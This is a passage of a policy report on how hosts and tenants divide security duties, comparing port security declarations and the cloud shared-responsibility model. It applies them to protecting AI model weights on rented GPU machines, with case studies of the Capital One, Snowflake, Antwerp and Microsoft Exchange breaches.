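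The host and tenant share responsibility for protecting the secrets in the room. If some people there do not have permission to see a particular programme's information, both must have procedures to keep it from them. The tenant can rely on the host for the walls and locks, but it must still secure its own documents, even though the host is accredited.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *SCIF Co-Utilization or Joint-Utilization Request and MOA Form* is much less detailed than a Declaration of Security. It has spaces for the location, classification level, storage, computer systems and duration, but no list of tasks to initial. Once both sides have completed and accepted the form, it counts as their formal agreement.

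The form can be this short because the agencies already follow the same technical standard, and the host must re-evaluate the room at least every five years. The form also has a space for waivers, which are permitted departures from the standard. Agencies must automatically accept each other's rooms only if the rooms have no waivers. An AI developer and a cloud provider could use an equally short agreement only if both followed a common standard that was similarly detailed.

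Organisations without that common background need to list more. The *Common Security Services Agreement*, a template for a parent company and a subsidiary at the same site, names the parent as host and lists the services it will provide, including controlling, copying and destroying classified documents.

### Whether a written split removes gaps

Writing down who does what can expose a disagreement before anything goes wrong. If neither the tanker's crew nor the terminal's staff will initial the waterside watch, both sides find out before loading begins, and no cargo can move until they agree. Delay is expensive, so they have a reason to agree quickly, but perhaps also to sign without much thought.

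The evidence that such agreements prevent incidents is weak. The Maritime Safety Committee's *Maritime Security Manual* (2011), a draft guide to the ISPS Code, mentions port facilities that reported markedly fewer thefts after the Code took effect. But those reports concern all the new measures together, and declarations were only a small part of them. The manual acknowledges that governments have struggled to measure effectiveness except through anecdotes.

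One objection is that tasks nobody thought to list go unassigned. The model declaration has no line for computer networks. Its first line covers "all security duties", but a party that initials it commits only to what is in its own approved plan. If neither plan covers the data link between the tanker and the terminal, neither party has agreed to protect it.

A longer list of tasks would help with known risks, and cloud providers publish detailed tables of this kind. A default is more useful for unforeseen risks. At airports, for example, the operator keeps any task that the agreement does not transfer. A developer and a cloud provider might list doors, repairs and log-ins but forget the diagnostic file that a server saves when it crashes, which could contain readable model weights. A clause assigning every unlisted task to one of them would make that party accountable, but it would not protect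 the file if that party did not know it existed.

A list is also useless without someone to sign it. A ship can request a declaration at a port that needs no security plan, but Marine Link points out that such a port probably has no security officer and that nobody there is likely to sign. ISPS Code guidance suggests that governments should have a contact point that can find a suitably qualified person ashore. This would work only if that person could get the port's staff to carry out the measures.

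When both parties sign, each may also relax, believing that the other is watching. Airport law avoids this by making one airline or tenant solely responsible for an area. Applying that rule everywhere would remove useful duplicate checks, since a gangway check can catch someone the gate guards missed. The tanker and the terminal can keep both checks if each carries out its own as though the other did not exist. Neither can see the whole waterside, so they need to divide that watch by area.

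A party can also sign the declaration without inspecting anything. American rules require the parties to implement the declaration before cargo moves, but the section on declarations does not require either to inspect the other's measures. On the model form, both signatories certify that the security arrangements of both the ship and the terminal meet the Code's requirements. A ship's master may therefore certify the security of a terminal gate he has never visited. Under a continuing declaration, he may rely on the same signature for almost three months, even if the guards at that gate change.

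The Maritime Safety Committee draft mentions reports of "varying levels of diligence" in applying the security measures. It does not single out declarations, but the reports make careless signing a reasonable worry. Even a careless signature identifies who made the promise, which helps after an incident. The tenant program gives an airport a stronger reason to check beforehand, because its legal protection depends on having done so. Port law could give terminals and ships a similar reason by protecting each from blame for the other's failure only if it had made an agreed check, such as visiting the gate or reading the patrol log.

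## Dividing duties by layer: the cloud model

A cloud provider with thousands of customers cannot negotiate security duties with each one, the way the staff of a tanker and an oil terminal can go through a list of tasks before each visit. It instead publishes one standard division of duties, called a shared responsibility model. The provider secures the lower layers of the computer system and the customer secures the upper ones.

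Engineers call these layers a stack, because each one runs on top of the one below. From the bottom up, they are:

1. The building, with its guards, doors, power and cooling.
2. The hardware, meaning the servers, chips, disks and network cables.
3. The firmware, which is software built into the hardware that starts the machine.
4. The virtualisation layer, which splits one physical machine into several virtual ones so that customers can share it.
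5. The operating system.
6. The applications, such as the program that passes users' questions to an AI model.
7. The data, including the model's weights.
8. The user accounts, which determine who can reach everything else.

Accounts fit the division by layer least well, because the operating system, the storage and the provider's own maintenance tools all have them. A stolen login can therefore let an attacker in at almost any layer.

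### Where the line falls

The dividing line moves up the stack as the customer buys a more complete service:

- **Rented space.** The host supplies the building, power and cooling. The customer brings its own machines and is responsible for everything on them.
- **Bare machines.** The provider also owns the hardware and maintains its firmware. The customer installs an operating system.
- **Infrastructure as a service.** The provider adds the virtualisation layer and rents out virtual machines.
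- **Platform as a service.** The provider runs the operating system too, and the customer supplies an application and its data.
- **Software as a service.** The provider runs a finished application. The customer still decides what data to put in it, who can log in and how to set the options.

The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. If a customer rents a virtual machine from the EC2 service, AWS is responsible for the virtualisation layer and everything below it. The customer must update the operating system, secure any software it installs and configure the firewall AWS supplies. With the S3 storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the storage software, while the customer manages its data, encryption options and permissions.

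One customer's duties can therefore differ from service to service. An AI developer that stores its weights in S3 and runs them on EC2 machines is responsible for the operating system on EC2 but not on S3. The weights move from one division of duties to the other each time an EC2 machine loads them from S3.

The provider's duties can even include securing the model weights. *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), a proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, makes the provider responsible for a model's security when customers use the model through the provider's platform. A developer that lets a cloud provider offer its model this way would rely on the provider to guard the weights.

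### How the providers' versions differ

According to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, a company that runs its own data centre has every security duty. As it moves to the cloud, some duties pass to Microsoft, but the company always remains responsible for its data, accounts, access management and endpoints (devices such as laptops and phones). Microsoft argues that the move improves security because companies with limited resources often leave duties undone. That is plausible for guarding buildings and replacing hardware, but the move helps less with the four duties the customer keeps, which include protecting the accounts that thieves often target.

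CoreWeave is a cloud company that rents out GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. Its *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* makes the client responsible for anything within the client's "absolute control". Port law has a broader test, which covers anyone who owns a facility or has operational control of it. Read literally, CoreWeave's phrase would exclude from the client's share anything that CoreWeave can also affect, which is a great deal because CoreWeave owns the machines.

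CoreWeave's lists of duties are more helpful. The client is responsible for its applications, its data and the operating systems on its virtual servers, while CoreWeave is responsible for the physical, network, compute and platform layers. But stored weights fall under both lists, because they are the client's data and also the contents of CoreWeave's storage. If someone copies them, the lists alone are not enough to determine which party failed in its duty.

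Microsoft also sets out a separate division of duties for AI services. Microsoft secures the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and the platform's safeguards, while customers protect their sensitive data and guard against malicious prompts. This division suits a company that uses someone else's model. A developer that rents machines to run its own model hosts the model itself, so the ordinary division for infrastructure fits it better.

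Unlike all three companies, Manral makes the user of infrastructure services responsible for securing the physical infrastructure, although the provider supplies it. A developer that rents machines in a distant building could not perform that duty. A customer should therefore read its own provider's version rather than assume that "shared responsibility" has a standard meaning.

A customer may divide its share of the duties internally. UW–Madison's *Shared Responsibility Model for Cloud Platforms (GCP, AWS and Azure)* treats the individual account holder as the customer. The university's cloud team offers tools and advice, but a researcher who opens an account must secure it. The provider may therefore have a contract with a large institution while the security of the upper layers depends on one busy person there.

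### Inherited, shared and customer-only controls

A layer contains many separate safeguards, and compliance rules deal with them one at a time. Each safeguard is a control, such as checking visitors at a door or locking an account after repeated failed log-ins. The main American catalogue is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which updated it in August 2025. It has 20 families of controls and three ways of implementing them:

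- A **common control** protects several systems, and someone other than the system's owner operates, assesses and monitors it. The owner inherits the protection.
- A **system-specific control** is mainly the system owner's job.
- A **hybrid control** has an inherited part and a system-specific part.

AWS uses similar categories. Its customers fully inherit its physical and environmental controls, such as the protection of its buildings. Some controls belong to the customer alone, such as keeping certain data within a particular security zone. Patching (installing software updates that fix flaws) is shared, but AWS and the customer patch different software. Their duties therefore don't overlap, whereas two parties watching the same stretch of water beside a tanker might each leave the job to the other.

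Inheritance saves money because one set of guards can protect hundreds of customers, but NIST warns that a common control can become a single point of failure. A hybrid control is risky if the parties don't know who manages each part.

NIST also cautions that two organisations can use the same control with different settings. Suppose a provider keeps visitor records for three months, while a developer has promised a government client that it can trace visitors for a year. Both can say they have the visitor records control, so the developer would discover the difference only by comparing the retention periods.

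FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services that its agencies use, requires providers to document where each control comes from. In a template for high-impact systems, FedRAMP (2023) separates controls that the customer must configure (for example, by turning on a second log-in check) from those for which it must supply extra hardware or software (for example, its own log-in product). Both leave work to the customer, but the provider has already built the first kind of safeguard and chosen its initial setting.

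The template also has an independent assessor test the provider's part of a shared control, while the agency tests its own part. The provider does not have to get the agency's part tested. Both parts could therefore pass despite a fault in the connection between them, unless the agency's test happens to cover it.

A provider can claim to inherit a control only from another service that FedRAMP has authorised. If it relies on an unauthorised supplier, it is fully responsible for the control, even if the supplier does the work. Similarly, a port operator that hires guards remains accountable for security at the gate.

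Customers receive the results in a spreadsheet called a customer responsibility matrix. One from cloud.gov, a government hosting platform, marks each control as the platform's, the customer's or shared, and gives guidance on which ones a customer can inherit in full or in part (*Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)*, 2021). In the mapping company Esri's *ArcGIS Online FedRAMP Moderate Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM) Worksheet*, customers are responsible for managing their users and log-in credentials, including changing any default credentials before use.

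### An AI model on rented GPU machines

Suppose an AI developer rents whole machines with GPUs from a cloud provider, installs its own operating system and serves a model to the public. The developer keeps checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, on the provider's storage service. The provider's staff maintain the machines through a management network, a separate connection that lets them restart or reinstall a machine remotely.

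The table applies the usual division to ten duties. It broadly agrees with *AWS FedRAMP Inheritance*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate. In that guide, AWS customers typically inherit physical protection, maintenance and most protection of storage media, and they share responsibility for access control. A contract could assign some of these duties differently.

| Duty | Who performs it | Who depends on it |
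|---|---|---|
| Guarding the building | Provider | The developer and every other customer with data inside |
| Vetting staff | Each party, for its own employees | The developer depends on checks of technicians it may never meet |
| Securing firmware | Provider | The developer, whose operating system starts on top of it, and the next customer to rent the machine |
| Protecting the management network | Provider | The developer, because an intruder there could take over its machines |
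| Managing encryption keys | The developer sets who can use them, and the provider may run the service that stores them | The developer, and its clients if the keys protect their data too |
| Managing user accounts | The developer adds and removes people, and the provider runs the log-in system for its cloud | Both, since the provider will obey instructions from a stolen account |
| Storing checkpoints | The provider runs the storage, and the developer sets permissions and encryption | The developer, and anyone a stolen model could harm |
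| Keeping logs | The provider records events in the building and its own systems, and the developer records events in its software | Both, when they investigate a break-in |
| Disposing of disks | Provider | The developer, especially if the disk holds readable weights |
| Patching | The provider patches firmware and its own services, and the developer patches the operating system and applications | Each depends on the other |

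The developer depends on all ten duties but performs none of them alone. It cannot post its own guard or inspect the management network, but it can reduce its dependence in some places. For example, if it encrypts a disk and keeps the key elsewhere, a technician who steals the disk cannot read the data. Disk encryption does not protect weights that are loaded to run the model. Customer-held keys and confidential computing address that problem only under further conditions.

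The developer also has to trust the layers below it more than the provider has to trust the layers above. Someone who controls the firmware or the management network may be able to defeat a carefully configured operating system, but a developer's weak password does not normally give an intruder control of the provider's building or firmware.

The provider still needs some cooperation from the developer. A firmware patch may require a restart, which interrupts the service to the developer's users. If the developer keeps asking for delays, the provider cannot install the patch on time. The contract should state how long the developer can postpone an urgent patch and who decides whether a patch is urgent.

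A customer who rents a bare-metal server may have deep access to its hardware. If that customer tampers with the firmware, the next customer could receive a compromised machine. The two customers have no contract with each other, so only the provider can check and restore the machine between rentals.

### Capital One: two layers in one theft

In 2019 an attacker stole data that the American bank Capital One kept with AWS. The bank had misconfigured a firewall program on a rented machine, which let the attacker relay requests through it to an AWS service that issued temporary credentials to the machine. By default, the service answered the machine's requests without requiring a separate token. The bank had given the credentials broad permissions, so the attacker could use them to access its stored files.

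The theft affected 106 million customers in the United States and Canada, according to Computer Weekly's *Capital One hit with $80m fine by US regulators*. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving major operations to the cloud and for failing to correct the deficiencies in time (OCC, 2020). The move had begun around 2015 (Willkie, *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations*, 2020), so the bank had about four years to find the problems.

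The Federal Reserve also ordered the board to submit a plan within 90 days for improving risk management, Banking Dive reported. *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the OCC's action as the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach or an alleged failure to follow its security guidelines.

These penalties are good evidence that a bank keeps its own security duties when it moves to the cloud. Because the regulators were judging how the bank managed its risks, the penalties provide little evidence about AWS's share of the responsibility. The OCC did not discuss the credential service's default behaviour when it announced the fine.

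In November 2019 AWS introduced a stricter version of that service, which requires a token obtained through a separate kind of request. This makes it much harder to exploit a misconfigured firewall in the same way. But AWS left the older version available, and customers had to turn it off themselves. AWS did not start making the stricter version the default for new machine types until 2024.

The division of duties made the bank responsible for the firewall and the permissions, and AWS responsible for the credential service. The attack depended on all three. If the bank had configured the firewall correctly, the attacker could not have reached the credential service by that route, and a stricter service would probably have stopped the attack despite the bank's mistake. Duties could be assigned by layer, but the behavior of one layer made a fault in another much more serious, and testing each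 layer alone could have missed how they combined.

### Snowflake: passwords without a second check

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to log in to many of its customers' accounts and take data. The accounts did not require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Snowflake offered MFA but left customers to decide whether to use it.

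The thieves had obtained the passwords mostly through infostealers, malicious programs that copy log-in details from infected computers. These computers did not belong to Snowflake. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigated the thefts and found no sign that they had begun with a breach of Snowflake's systems, according to SecurityWeek. It traced every case it handled to customers' credentials.

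Some of those credentials still worked even though criminals had held them since November 2020. Mandiant found that credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had been exposed before, according to The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026). The customers had also not used allow lists, which limit log-ins to trusted networks. A new password, a second factor or an allow list might on its own have stopped a particular theft.

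The thefts exposed records of at least 100 million people. AT&T alone lost call and text records from six months of 2022 for nearly all its mobile customers. The number of affected companies is less certain. Mandiant and Snowflake originally said they had notified 165 organisations of possible exposure, but prosecutors now use that figure for customers whose accounts the thieves compromised. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* gives "over 165" in one paragraph and "over 150" in another.

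The Hacker News puts the companies' losses at more than $9.5 million, excluding the losses of their own customers. Connor Moucka, a Canadian who personally took at least $495,000, pleaded guilty in August 2026. *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts* (Markovic, 2026) reported that September that a former American soldier had received a 70-month sentence for his part. The criminal cases do not settle how Snowflake and its customers should have divided the work of keeping the thieves out.

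Snowflake then changed its rules in stages. It made password requirements stricter, according to Krebs (2026) in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*. Dark Reading's *Snowflake Rolls Out Mandatory MFA Plan* reports that Snowflake also turned on MFA by default for human users of accounts created from October 2024. For existing accounts, Snowflake planned to block password-only log-ins by November 2025.

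By October 2025 that date had slipped to August 2026, and Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* moved it to October 2026 after customers complained that the timetable was complex. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) introduced a tool that finds users who do not meet the new requirements and lets customers extend deadlines. Even the final rule exempts trial accounts and "reader" accounts. The transition was due to end about two and a half years after the thefts began.

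### Who is responsible for a default?

One argument for holding the customers responsible is that they could have prevented the thefts without Snowflake's help. They controlled their accounts and knew which employees needed them. They could have turned on MFA, and many had left the same passwords in place for years. Several were large companies that could afford security staff. If a provider offers a working safeguard and a customer doesn't use it, blaming the provider seems unfair.

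Customers also know things about their log-ins that a provider may not, such as which accounts belong to people and which belong to programs that fetch data every night. A program cannot enter a code from a phone, so a sudden requirement for MFA could stop legitimate work. The delays to Snowflake's timetable make this concern credible, although one cannot tell from them how many customers really needed more time.

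Only the provider can choose the setting that applies when a customer does nothing. It can offer a safeguard, turn it on by default or make it compulsory. If the provider only offers multi-factor authentication (MFA), customers remain exposed until they turn it on. If MFA is on by default, customers lose its protection only by turning it off, and the provider can warn them when they do. One decision by the provider then protects thousands of accounts, whereas leaving MFA off requires thousands of administrators to turn it on themselves.

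The fact that 165 customers made the same mistake is only limited evidence that the product encouraged it. The thieves could enter only accounts for which they had working passwords, and a fair comparison would need the number of customers that had turned MFA on.

Snowflake changed the default for new accounts within about six months of the first thefts, so the change was evidently feasible. Changing existing accounts took far longer, partly because customers had built their systems around the old setting. The argument against Snowflake is therefore strong for new accounts and weaker for existing ones. Providers should choose defaults carefully at the start, because a lax default becomes harder to correct as more customers rely on it.

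American government rules still leave most of the mandatory duties to customers. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires providers to write instructions for configuring their services securely and make them available to customers, but it says only that providers "should" set secure defaults. That recommendation covers only administrators and other privileged accounts, though ordinary users' stolen passwords can also expose valuable data. FedRAMP's draft *Agency Use* (2026), which covers the customer's duties, says that agencies must review the provider's guide and configure the relevant settings.

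Customers may not have time to read a guide before an attack. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the gap between the disclosure of a software flaw and its active use by attackers shrank from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. The report recommends more automatic defences. Google sells such defences, so it has an interest in the advice, but the shorter gap does favour protections that work before an administrator acts.

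Google now describes its approach as "shared fate", and Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* uses the phrase "shared destiny". Both suggest that the provider should care whether its customers succeed at their share of the work, but a customer cannot tell from either who will do a given task, such as turning on MFA.

A fairer division would make the provider responsible for a service's default settings and the customer responsible for changes that weaken them. For older accounts, the provider would warn customers about settings it no longer considers safe and set a date for ending them, and customers would have to act on the warning or explain why they needed longer. An AI developer's new checkpoint storage would start out private, with MFA required for anyone who can read it. If the developer then opened the storage to a contractor who had only a password, the developer would be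 responsible for that decision.

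## Visibility: what each party can see of the whole

Dividing duties by layer makes one party responsible for each safeguard, but the other party may notice a failure first, or neither may notice it. Visibility is what a party can observe of a system's state and events, as distinct from control, which is what it can change. A terminal's guards may watch an intruder on camera in a neighbouring yard they have no right to enter, and a port authority may run a firewall without recording what passes through it.

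Visibility also requires a party to record events as they happen, keep the records until someone needs them, and employ people who can interpret them.

### Four views of a port

In a landlord port, where a private company leases its terminal, the main parties typically see different parts of the site:

| Party | What it usually sees | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Port authority | Lorries at the outer gate, the shared roads, and traffic on any network it runs | Which container a lorry has come for, and whether it should have it |
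| Terminal operator | Its own gate and yard, and the release of each container | Whether the haulage firm really sent the driver |
| Ship | The gangway, the deck, the water alongside, and conditions at its recent ports | Almost everything beyond the quay |
| Government | Threat intelligence, security plans and incident reports from many sites | Daily events, until someone reports them or an inspector visits |

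If a driver arrives with a stolen release code, the port authority sees one more lorry, and the terminal sees a valid code for a container that is ready to go. The haulage firm due to collect the container knows it has sent nobody, but it has no one at the gate. Each party's own records look normal, so the parties would have to compare them to discover the theft before the lorry left.

Ports and their partners find it hard to share even general warnings. *Maritime Port Digitization and Systemic Cyber Risk*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS, describes supply-chain partners struggling to exchange cybersecurity information, so lessons from one port do not help others. Yet their computer networks are connected, and an intruder in a shipping company's system may be able to reach the port's.

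### Antwerp: collecting someone else's containers

Traffickers exploited this kind of gap at the Belgian port of Antwerp for about two years from June 2011. According to prosecutors cited in the BBC's *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack*, a Dutch-based group hid cocaine and heroin among legitimate cargo from South America, including timber and bananas. Its hackers broke into the networks of at least two companies in the port and obtained the containers' locations and security details. This let the group send its own drivers to take the containers before the rightful owners arrived.

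The hackers began by emailing malicious software to staff. When a firewall blocked that route, they broke into the premises and attached devices that recorded what employees typed and transmitted it wirelessly. A firewall monitors network traffic, so it could not detect a device attached by hand. A cleaner or a guard in the office would have had a better chance of spotting it.

Workers first suspected the plot when entire containers disappeared. SecurityWeek's *Drug Traffickers Hacked Shipping Systems to Track Large Drug Shipments* reports that several companies also complained of hacking in 2012 and that shippers called in the police. Officers eventually seized about a tonne of cocaine and a similar amount of heroin. The BBC report says police did not know how much the group had moved in total.

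If the traffickers had wanted only the data, no container would have disappeared and the workers might not have suspected anything. Checking each collection with the haulage firm might have exposed the false drivers sooner, unless the hackers could also tamper with the firm's replies.

In 2018 the authorities at Rotterdam noticed a related fraud because they could see many cases at once. *Inside Job*, an investigation by OCCRP, a network of journalists who cover organised crime, describes a rise in reports of containers that had vanished, gone to the wrong address or turned up in unexpected places. Traffickers were hacking systems or using corrupt port employees to get the PIN codes that release containers, then posing as the assigned transport company. A company that had lost only one container could put it down to a clerical error and had little reason to suspect a new smuggling method.

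### What a cloud provider can and cannot see

A cloud provider monitors its customers' machines closely enough to send accurate bills and keep the equipment working, but it does not normally see what the customers are computing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what providers collect, drawing on their privacy policies, public data and interviews. The aim was to find out whether providers could help governments enforce rules on AI developers, but the answers also matter for security:

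| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Data on a group of linked machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at some cost in performance |
| Data on one machine | How hard its chips and memory are working | Some providers collect it | Partly, at a similar cost |
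| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | Not normally, by design | No need to |

A provider can infer a good deal about a customer's workload from the middle rows. In 2024, training a leading model meant running tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. The provider can also use the size of the rented cluster and the length of the rental to estimate the most computing a customer could have done.

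Such inferences have limits. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data about the machines. But researchers had run most of the test workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, and real customers are more varied. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer trying to hide its work would make the task harder.

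The same data could help detect the theft of weights. A large transfer to the internet in the middle of a training run would look odd to the provider. But once the developer opens the model to public use, the machines running it send out answers all day, and a thief could hide a slow transfer of the weights in that traffic. In either case, the provider would see how much data left but normally not what it was.

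The developer, by contrast, knows who opened a checkpoint, which engineer changed the code and whether anyone planned a transfer, although its monitoring of a training cluster may have gaps. It does not see the building, the firmware or the provider's management network. If an intruder came in through any of these, the developer's logs might contain no trace of the intrusion.

A developer also cannot see activity on the accounts of the provider's other customers. If someone tries stolen passwords on twenty companies' accounts from the same internet address, each company sees one odd log-in, while the provider can see all twenty.

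A regulator usually sees the least of the three, because it relies on what companies choose or have to report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep records of customers' computing and hand over relevant information when they find a violation or receive a lawful request. Customers could evade this by splitting their work among several providers, so providers would need to report in a standard format that lets a regulator combine their reports. The proposal built partly on a 2023 American executive order that the next administration revoked, so its legal scheme is out of date, but its account of the technical data does not depend on that order.

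### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service

In June 2023 a customer of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, noticed a break-in that Microsoft had missed. The intruders, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that investigators associate with the Chinese government, had been reading mail on the service since at least May. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a former American public-private body that investigated major cyber incidents.

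When someone logs in to a service like this, the host issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is. The host signs each token with a secret key so that its mail servers can recognise it as genuine. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. The group could use this key to forge tokens without knowing anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mailboxes too.

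The group could therefore enter almost any Exchange Online account. It targeted the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

On 15 June the State Department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day an alert the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. It used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The team had three years' experience of investigating odd mailbox activity and had worked out which applications normally opened its mail, so the alert could flag any departure from the pattern.

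Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium service, which the State Department had as part of its G5 licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had it. Buying the licence was not enough on its own, because the log was so large that few organizations studied it in detail, and the activity it recorded in June could have been innocent. Big Yellow Taxi had also produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

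The State Department could see that someone was reading its mail, but not how. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen a password or compromised a device, and did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June. Only Microsoft could then recognise its own key, disable it and identify most of the other victims. Microsoft might have gone on missing the intrusion if the department had not alerted it, and the department needed Microsoft's records to learn how far the intrusion extended.

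The Commerce Department, which did not have the premium logs, learned of its losses from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft initially dated the intruders' access to 21 June, but its later logs put the first access at 6 June. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the department, but this captured only new events. It had not collected the earlier logs for customers without the licence, so they had to rely on Microsoft's account of what had happened in their mailboxes. British victims had the same problem, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

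Microsoft's own view was also incomplete. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion might have begun before the published date of 15 May, because that date reflected a standard practice of keeping logs for 30 days. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key without establishing when or how it happened. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation, that the key had been in a snapshot of a crashed system's memory. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such snapshot contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. In the meantime, customers judged their risks assuming that Microsoft had found the cause.

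The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. One reason it gave was that Microsoft had relied on a customer to detect the loss of such an important key. It also found that other large providers had safeguards that could have blocked or revealed this kind of attack.

The Board recommended that providers stop charging extra for security logs. It also recommended that they log all access to customers' business data, including their own, and keep those logs for at least six months. Without a record of the provider's access, a customer cannot see what the host's staff or systems do with its data. For signing keys and similar secrets, the Board wanted providers to keep records for at least two years after the key expires. That would have helped with the missing history of the 2016 key if Microsoft had recorded the relevant events.

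### More logs and more to read

Microsoft had begun to change its policy before the Board finished. In February 2024 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that all agencies using Microsoft's audit service, whatever their licence, would get the expanded logs, including the one the State Department had used. Microsoft would switch the logs on automatically and keep them for 180 days instead of 90.

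Customers may still have to pay to analyze logs they receive for free. In *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook* (ckahsen, 2024), the Microsoft specialist Casey Kahsen warned agencies that up to ten times as much data could flow into their analysis tools and told them to plan for the cost. Two logs of users' searches, which he called critical for tracking intruders, stayed off by default. Other customers worldwide would receive the changes gradually.

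In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a step-by-step guide to detecting intruders with the new logs, but an organisation needs staff to follow it. The Board expected many customers to need additional or outside help with analysis, so equal access to logs will not let a small company see as much as the State Department can. A host that wants small customers to notice intrusions would also have to supply ready-made alerts.

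### Flaws that only the host knows about

A customer also needs to know about weaknesses in the host's systems, even those that nobody has exploited. For ordinary software, customers usually learn of flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it. They look up the number and install the fix. Cloud providers can often repair a flaw in their service without the customer's help, and for years they had little reason to disclose such flaws.

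A 2019 rule allowed CVE numbers for cloud flaws that required action from customers or other companies. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) explains that the company issued them when it wanted to tell people to act. The flaw that opened government mailboxes in 2023 would not have received a number under that practice, because Microsoft could fix it without its customers. The Board therefore recommended that providers disclose every vulnerability through the CVE system, whether or not customers have to act.

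Cloud providers now disclose some of the flaws in their own services. In June 2024, Microsoft announced a new class of CVEs for its cloud services (*Toward greater transparency*, 2024), and Google made a similar commitment that year. Both commitments cover only critical flaws, according to Sara Ann Brackett's brief for the Atlantic Council, *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026). The commitments have led to disclosures. Security Point Break (2026) reported on eight flaws in Microsoft's cloud services in May 2026, and Google Cloud (2026) gave a CVE number to a critical flaw that it had patched on 11 September. None of these flaws required customers to do anything.

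A customer can still use such a notice to search its own logs for signs that someone exploited the flaw while it was open, or to take the provider's record into account when renewing a contract. Customers cannot recover information that the provider never published, but they could filter out notices they don't need if flaws requiring no action carried a simple label. Without that label, thousands of notices about problems already solved could bury the few that need action. The National Vulnerability Database, the main American catalogue, had about 339,000 entries in March 2026.

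The Atlantic Council brief objects that severity ratings involve judgement, so a provider that discloses only what it rates as critical influences how safe its service appears. Counting CVEs could mislead even a careful customer, because a candid provider would look worse than a secretive one. A flaw without a CVE number also cannot go on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which limits what the government can tell the public.

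No one systematically checks whether a flaw in one provider's cloud exists in another's. The providers run separate programmes that pay outside researchers to report flaws, and Brackett found no mechanism for combining the results. Yet clouds share components, so a single flaw can affect several of them. In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz reported a flaw in Nvidia software that could let a program escape the container isolating it from the rest of the machine. The flaw affected customers of different providers, so an AI developer that had spread its models across two clouds might have been exposed in both.

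The brief also notes that the government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025. The Board had persuaded Microsoft to answer detailed questions and had interviewed its competitors, which an individual customer would struggle to do. Brackett recommends that Congress re-establish the Board with the power to demand evidence.

### What two weak signals are worth together

The State Department investigated an ambiguous alert that turned out to be real. Most such alerts are false, and a party that sees only its own alerts has no easy way to tell which deserve attention. A simple calculation shows how much a second party's view can help.

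Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that an intruder is copying a developer's weights. The developer gets an alert because someone has read an unusual number of checkpoint files, and the cloud provider gets one because an unusual amount of data has left the machines. Each alert is 50 times more likely on a day with an intrusion than on a day without one.

By Bayes' rule, each party multiplies the odds it started with by the strength of its evidence. The starting odds are 1 to 9,999. After one alert they are 50 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.5%. The developer and the provider could each reasonably decide that a 1 in 200 chance does not justify waking anyone up. If they pool the two alerts, and the alerts are independent, the odds become:

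1 × 50 × 50 to 9,999 = 2,500 to 9,999

That is about a 20% chance that someone is copying the model, which few developers would ignore. A third independent signal of the same strength, perhaps a government warning about the internet address receiving the data, would raise the chance to about 93%.

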